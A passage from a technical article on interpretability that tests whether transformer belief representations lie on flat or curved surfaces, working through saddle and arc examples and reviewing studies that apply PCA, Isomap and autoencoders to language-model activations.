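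Running Levinson's pipeline on a network trained on this text would test the pipeline against true beliefs, but no published study appears to have done so. The test would be hard because eight states require seven independent coordinates and even a supervised probe reached an $R^2$ of only 0.49. The same work includes a control network trained on text in which the hidden variable jumped to any other state with equal probability. A probe on that network reached 0.41 on the original documents, so most of the score does not depend on learning the correct transitions.

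## Testing whether the belief surface is flat or curved

Isomap and nonlinear autoencoders can follow a curved surface, which may give them an advantage over PCA. PCA can still work on a curved surface if the surface looks undistorted from some direction and PCA finds that direction. It fails when the surface folds back on itself, because then no flat projection shows the beliefs correctly.

### Two factors on a saddle

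Suppose that a generator consists of two independent machines with two hidden states each. An observer gives probability $p$ to the first state of one machine and $q$ to the first state of the other. The belief about both machines together has four entries:

$$b = \bigl(pq,\; p(1-q),\; (1-p)q,\; (1-p)(1-q)\bigr).$$

These points lie in a tetrahedron but cover only a surface inside it, which statisticians call the surface of independence, as *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Latent Class Models For Contingency Table Data* (2007) explains. Its shape becomes clear if we write $u = p-\tfrac12$ and $v = q-\tfrac12$. Then

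$$b = \tfrac14(1,1,1,1) + u\,e_1 + v\,e_2 + 2uv\,e_3,$$

where $e_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$, $e_2 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $e_3 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Seen along $e_3$, the surface is a square with coordinates $u$ and $v$. Its height above the square is $2uv$, which makes it a saddle. It has two intrinsic dimensions, but a linear description needs three.

If $p$ and $q$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, $u$ and $v$ each have variance 1/12, and the height has variance $4 \times (1/12)^2 = 1/36$. The three coordinates are uncorrelated, so they are the principal components, with 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 of the variance. The first two components therefore recover $p$ and $q$ exactly, up to a rotation. Their affine score is 1 for $p$ and $q$ but 0.86 for the four joint probabilities. The lower score is misleading, since multiplying $p$ and $q$ recovers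 the joint probabilities.

The result is fairly robust. If $p$ and $q$ range only from 0.5 to 1, the surface tilts and the top two components capture some of the height, but the affine score for $p$ and $q$ is still 0.99. Two-component PCA is less reliable when the observer is nearly always certain, because the points gather at the tetrahedron's four corners and the three variances become almost equal. The variances then no longer identify the right plane, but keeping a third component solves this.

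Isomap does worse on the saddle, because no map can flatten it without stretching. *How do correlations shape the landscape of information?* (2023) points out that two straight lines run through every point of the surface, one with constant $p$ and one with constant $q$. The line at $p = 1/2$ has length 1, while those at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ have length $\sqrt2$. In any affine copy of the $(p, q)$ square, all three lines would have the same length, so an embedding that preserves path lengths cannot be affine.

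Shai and colleagues work through a similar two-factor example and show that a linear map takes the saddle to the flat square without losing information. Adding the first two joint probabilities, for instance, gives $p$. A network could use the saddle representation, but the transformers they trained on five processes stored the factors separately.

### A surface that folds back

Suppose a network stores a single number along a semicircle, with its values evenly spaced. The first principal component accounts for 84 per cent of the variance and keeps the values in order, though it squeezes them together near the ends. A linear regression on both coordinates of the semicircle predicts the number with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

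If the arc is almost a full turn, two different numbers share nearly every position on the first principal component. Linear regression on both components reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.61, and there are no further components to add because the arc lies in a plane. Isomap could unroll the arc and recover the number if no link in the neighbour graph crosses the small gap between the ends.

### Four tests, in order

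The table gives the expected results of four tests on surfaces of known shape, calculated without noise. Dimensions are the number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance. The last column gives the share of the variance that a linear autoencoder misses but an ideal nonlinear one could recover, when each has as many code units as the surface has intrinsic dimensions.

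| Surface | Dimensions of the whole | Path length divided by straight distance | $R^2$ of a linear probe | Possible gain from a nonlinear autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled flat triangle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worked example of Mess3, stored flat | 2 | About 1.6 across the central hole | 1 | 0 |
| Two-factor saddle | 3 | 1.27 between opposite corners | 1 for $p$ and $q$ | 14% |
| Arc of half a turn | 2 | 1.57 between the ends | 0.99 | 16% |
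| Arc of almost a full turn | 2 | Very large between the ends | 0.61 | About 50% |

**1. This test compares the PCA dimension of the whole cloud with that of small neighbourhoods.** If both are two, the surface is flat. If the whole needs more dimensions than its parts, the surface may be curved, because a small patch of a curved surface is nearly flat. *Iterated Diffusion Maps for Feature Identification* (2015) gives the rule that the spread along the surface shrinks in proportion to the radius of the neighbourhood, while spread in other directions shrinks at least as fast as the radius squared. On the saddle, the height accounts for 14 per cent of the variance overall but only 0.7 per cent in a central patch a fifth as wide.

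Noise limits how small the patches can be. The noisy control cloud described earlier has a variance of about 0.0002 in each direction, so the saddle's height would stand out only in patches where $p$ and $q$ vary by at least 0.3. In smaller patches, noise also inflates the dimension count. *Which Spatial Partition Trees are Adaptive to Intrinsic Dimension?* (2012) found that a noisy Swiss roll looked full-dimensional in small neighbourhoods and two-dimensional in larger ones. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (2019) reports that strong curvature can inflate the count too.

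A single neighbourhood size is therefore not enough. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a better procedure, which runs PCA on balls of increasing radius and looks for a range of radii where a clear gap separates the first few eigenvalues from the rest. A large model may have no such range. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) found that PCA on nearest neighbours gave a very noisy estimate of the local directions in language models.

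A belief fractal makes the dimension count still harder to interpret, because a small patch of a perfectly flat triangle can look one-dimensional. In the worked example, four repeats of a token shrink differences so unevenly that one direction has roughly 92 per cent of the variance. Running the same test on the exact beliefs shows which counts to expect. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) notes that points can lie close to a plane without covering all of it, so a good local fit does not show that the data fill the plane.

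**2. Compare path lengths with straight distances.** If the ratio of path length to straight distance is near 1 everywhere, the surface is flat and has no large holes. A higher ratio does not prove that the surface is curved, because the flat Mess3 figure has a higher ratio than the curved saddle and about the same ratio as a half-turn arc.

The first test helps to resolve this, because if the whole cloud has only two linear dimensions, it lies in a plane and any detours come from holes or noise. Comparing detours at short distances also helps. For two points a straight distance $d$ apart on an arc of radius $R$, the ratio of arc length to straight distance is about $1 + d^2/(24R^2)$, which approaches 1 as the points get closer. But Mess3 has holes at many scales, so its detours should persist at short distances, down to the scale of the noise.

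The ratio can indicate where a nonlinear method would help. *PersonaManifold* (2026) used distances between a language model's representations of personas to predict how similarly the personas behave. Replacing straight distances with path-based ones improved the score by 11 to 12 per cent for the quarter of pairs with the highest ratios and by 1 to 1.5 per cent for the quarter with the lowest. Part of the improvement came from a separate correction for directions with unequal variance.

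**3. Where the true beliefs are known, one can compare a linear probe with a nonlinear one.** If the nonlinear probe does no better on held-out contexts, an affine map recovers the beliefs just as well. If it does much better, either the surface folds or the probe has calculated the beliefs from tokens stored in the activations. Running the same nonlinear probe on an untrained network helps distinguish these explanations.

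A successful linear probe does not show that the surface is flat. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve that needed six principal components to capture 95 per cent of its variance. A linear probe predicting position along a semicircle would have almost the same $R^2$.

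A linear regression from beliefs to activations, the reverse of a linear probe, tests whether the surface is flat. For the saddle, $p$ and $q$ leave a seventh of the variance in the activations unexplained, and adding their product as a third predictor explains the rest. For a three-state HMM, the added predictors are the squares and the product of two belief coordinates. If they clearly improve the fit on held-out contexts, the surface is curved, even if a linear probe recovers the beliefs perfectly.

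**4. Linear and nonlinear autoencoders.** This test compares the held-out reconstruction error of a linear and a nonlinear autoencoder with the same number of code units. Lower error from the nonlinear one suggests that the surface is curved, but doesn't show that its code is a better embedding. On the saddle, a two-unit linear autoencoder returns $p$ and $q$ exactly even though it misses the height, while a nonlinear one can reconstruct everything from a code that distorts $p$ and $q$. It helps to repeat the comparison with three units, because the nonlinear autoencoder's advantage on the saddle should then disappear.

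If a nonlinear autoencoder has no lower test loss than a linear one, that is only weak evidence that the belief surface is flat. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* describes an idealised model with a single code unit in which linear autoencoders had a lower test loss than nonlinear ones, even though the linear ones missed the hidden factors.

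No published study appears to have run these four tests together on transformers trained on HMMs. Studies of larger models offer partial evidence, though they differ in how much is known about the true beliefs.

### Beliefs about a normal distribution

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, so its output can be compared directly with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two matched closely.

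They then varied the mean from 300 to 700, holding the standard deviation at 100, and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200, holding the mean at 500. In PCA plots of the activations, each series formed a smooth, strongly curved line. A linear classifier identified which of nine means had generated a list with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a classifier trained to separate means of 300 and 350 worked only for nearby means, so no single direction represented the mean across the range.

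The curvature affected attempts to change the model's belief. Sarfati and colleagues started from activations for a mean of 300 and moved halfway along the straight line to activations for a mean of 700. The output's mean shifted to 500, but its spread became much too large. When they moved along a smooth curve through the average activations for the intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100.

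This result does not rule out a flat belief simplex. A straight line between two probability distributions passes through mixtures of them. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with means 300 and 700 and standard deviation 100 has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224, so it is not the normal distribution halfway between them. The set of normal distributions is therefore curved even inside a flat simplex of all distributions over the numbers. If the network stored probabilities linearly, moving along a straight line would produce the kind of broadening that Sarfati and colleagues observed. If it stored their logarithms linearly, the standard deviation at the halfway point would still be 100.

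PCA with enough components can preserve a flat simplex of distributions, but recovering the mean and standard deviation as two coordinates requires a nonlinear step. Sarfati and colleagues also tried, without success, to predict activations by adding one contribution for the mean to another for the standard deviation. That failure alone doesn't rule out PCA, because the saddle's height term $2uv$ also makes such a sum fail. The curved lines are stronger evidence, because lines on the saddle with one factor held constant are straight.

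The study did not compare PCA with Isomap, UMAP or an autoencoder. It also labelled activations by the distribution that generated the numbers, which can differ from the model's belief. When the mean switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model adapted quickly, but an ideal observer who assumed a fixed distribution would still have estimated the mean at about 392 after 300 more numbers.

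The curve used for steering cannot replace an unsupervised embedding. Fitting it requires labels with a known order, and it provides no path between points that lie off it (*Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, 2026). PCA remains useful as a first step. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reduced activations from Llama 3.1 8B to 64 principal components before fitting its curves, and found that distances along the curves correlated strongly with distances between the model's outputs.

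### A planted ring and a misleading PCA plot

The hidden variable in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* has eight states arranged in a ring. At each token it stays in the same state with 95 per cent probability and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring states. The trained network has 110 million parameters.

A flat belief surface can also produce a ring-shaped plot. PCA of the ideal observer's beliefs shows a ring, although the beliefs lie in a flat seven-dimensional simplex. If the observer were only ever uncertain between two neighbouring states, the beliefs would form a closed loop of eight edges. The path along the loop between opposite corners would be four times as long as the straight-line distance, without any curvature. Real beliefs fill some of the space between the edges, so the actual ratio would be lower.

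The study's main geometric result concerns the states rather than the beliefs. Jerpelea, its author, averaged the activations for each of the eight states and plotted the averages with PCA. In layers 9 to 11, they formed a ring in the correct order. But activations just after a switch can still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and these traces alone can arrange the averages in a ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch in each document, the first two principal components no longer showed a ring.

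A search in other directions found the ring. At layer 11, the best-fitting circular pattern explained 38 per cent of the variance between the averages, and the true order of the states ranked first among all 2,520 possible orders. In the two control networks, the true order ranked near the middle. The effect is real but modest, since the mean share of variance explained over all orders is 29 per cent. That mean is exactly 2/7 because the eight averages vary in at most seven dimensions and the pattern uses two.

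Two-component PCA was therefore misleading, because it showed a ring that averaging could have produced and hid the weaker ring that remained after removing that effect. The search that found the weaker ring required labels for the states and a hypothesis about their shape. Averages can also hide variation within each group, so they are only limited evidence about individual contexts. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about its own plots of averages.

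The study doesn't determine whether the beliefs themselves lie on a curved surface. The low $R^2$ of its linear probe could reflect curved storage, weak learning or interference from everything else in the text. Since the true beliefs are known, comparing this probe with a nonlinear one and predicting activations from beliefs would help distinguish these explanations.

### Emotions and the value of a second dimension

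In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) compared several embedding methods on activations from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They asked the models to name the emotion in Reddit comments and kept the activations from correct answers. For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier and used its accuracy as the distance between the two. They had 20 emotions to embed for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

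They embedded these distances with Isomap and with classical multidimensional scaling (MDS), which is Isomap's final step applied without the neighbour graph. They chose Isomap's number of neighbours to maximise trustworthiness, which measures how well an embedding avoids false neighbours. The table shows how much Isomap improved trustworthiness over classical MDS, averaged over layers.

| Model | One coordinate | Two | Three | Four |
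|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.155 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.011 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.099 | −0.024 | −0.026 | −0.011 |

Isomap did noticeably better than MDS only when the embedding had one coordinate. Choi and Weber attribute this to a V-shaped arrangement, with neutral text at the point and positive and negative emotions along the arms. Isomap can unroll the V into a line. With two coordinates, MDS can show both arms, and Isomap's advantage disappears, even though Choi and Weber had favoured Isomap by tuning its neighbour count on the same score used for the comparison.

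UMAP, tuned in the same way with 3 to 12 neighbours, gave mixed results. Choi and Weber compared each two-dimensional embedding with human ratings of how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. In Gemma, 41 of 42 layers matched the ratings better than chance with UMAP, against 36 with MDS. In Mistral, MDS did better, with 17 of 32 layers against 10 for UMAP. In a replication on LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, the count was 34 of 80 layers for each method.

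Choi and Weber also report that path lengths were between 1.00 and 1.80 times the straight distances for the middle 80 per cent of pairs in Gemma, and between 0.80 and 1.42 times in Mistral. They interpret this as modest curvature, but nearly equidistant points could also produce high ratios on a flat surface. If points are equidistant, any two without a direct link are at least two links apart, which gives a ratio of 2 or more. The emotions in Gemma were nearly equidistant, because the average classifier accuracy was above 0.9 at every layer and accuracy cannot exceed 1. The ratios below 1 in Mistral would be impossible if the straight distances were the ones used to build the graph, so the comparison probably used distances from the MDS embedding.

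The study cannot show which method best recovers belief states, because its points are emotion categories rather than contexts and human ratings are not the model's beliefs. Choi and Weber tested one practical consequence of the V in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct by steering the model towards anger either through neutral or directly. Three people rated the coherence of 20 sentences from each route on a ten-point scale, and the averages were almost identical, at 2.40 through neutral and 2.47 directly.
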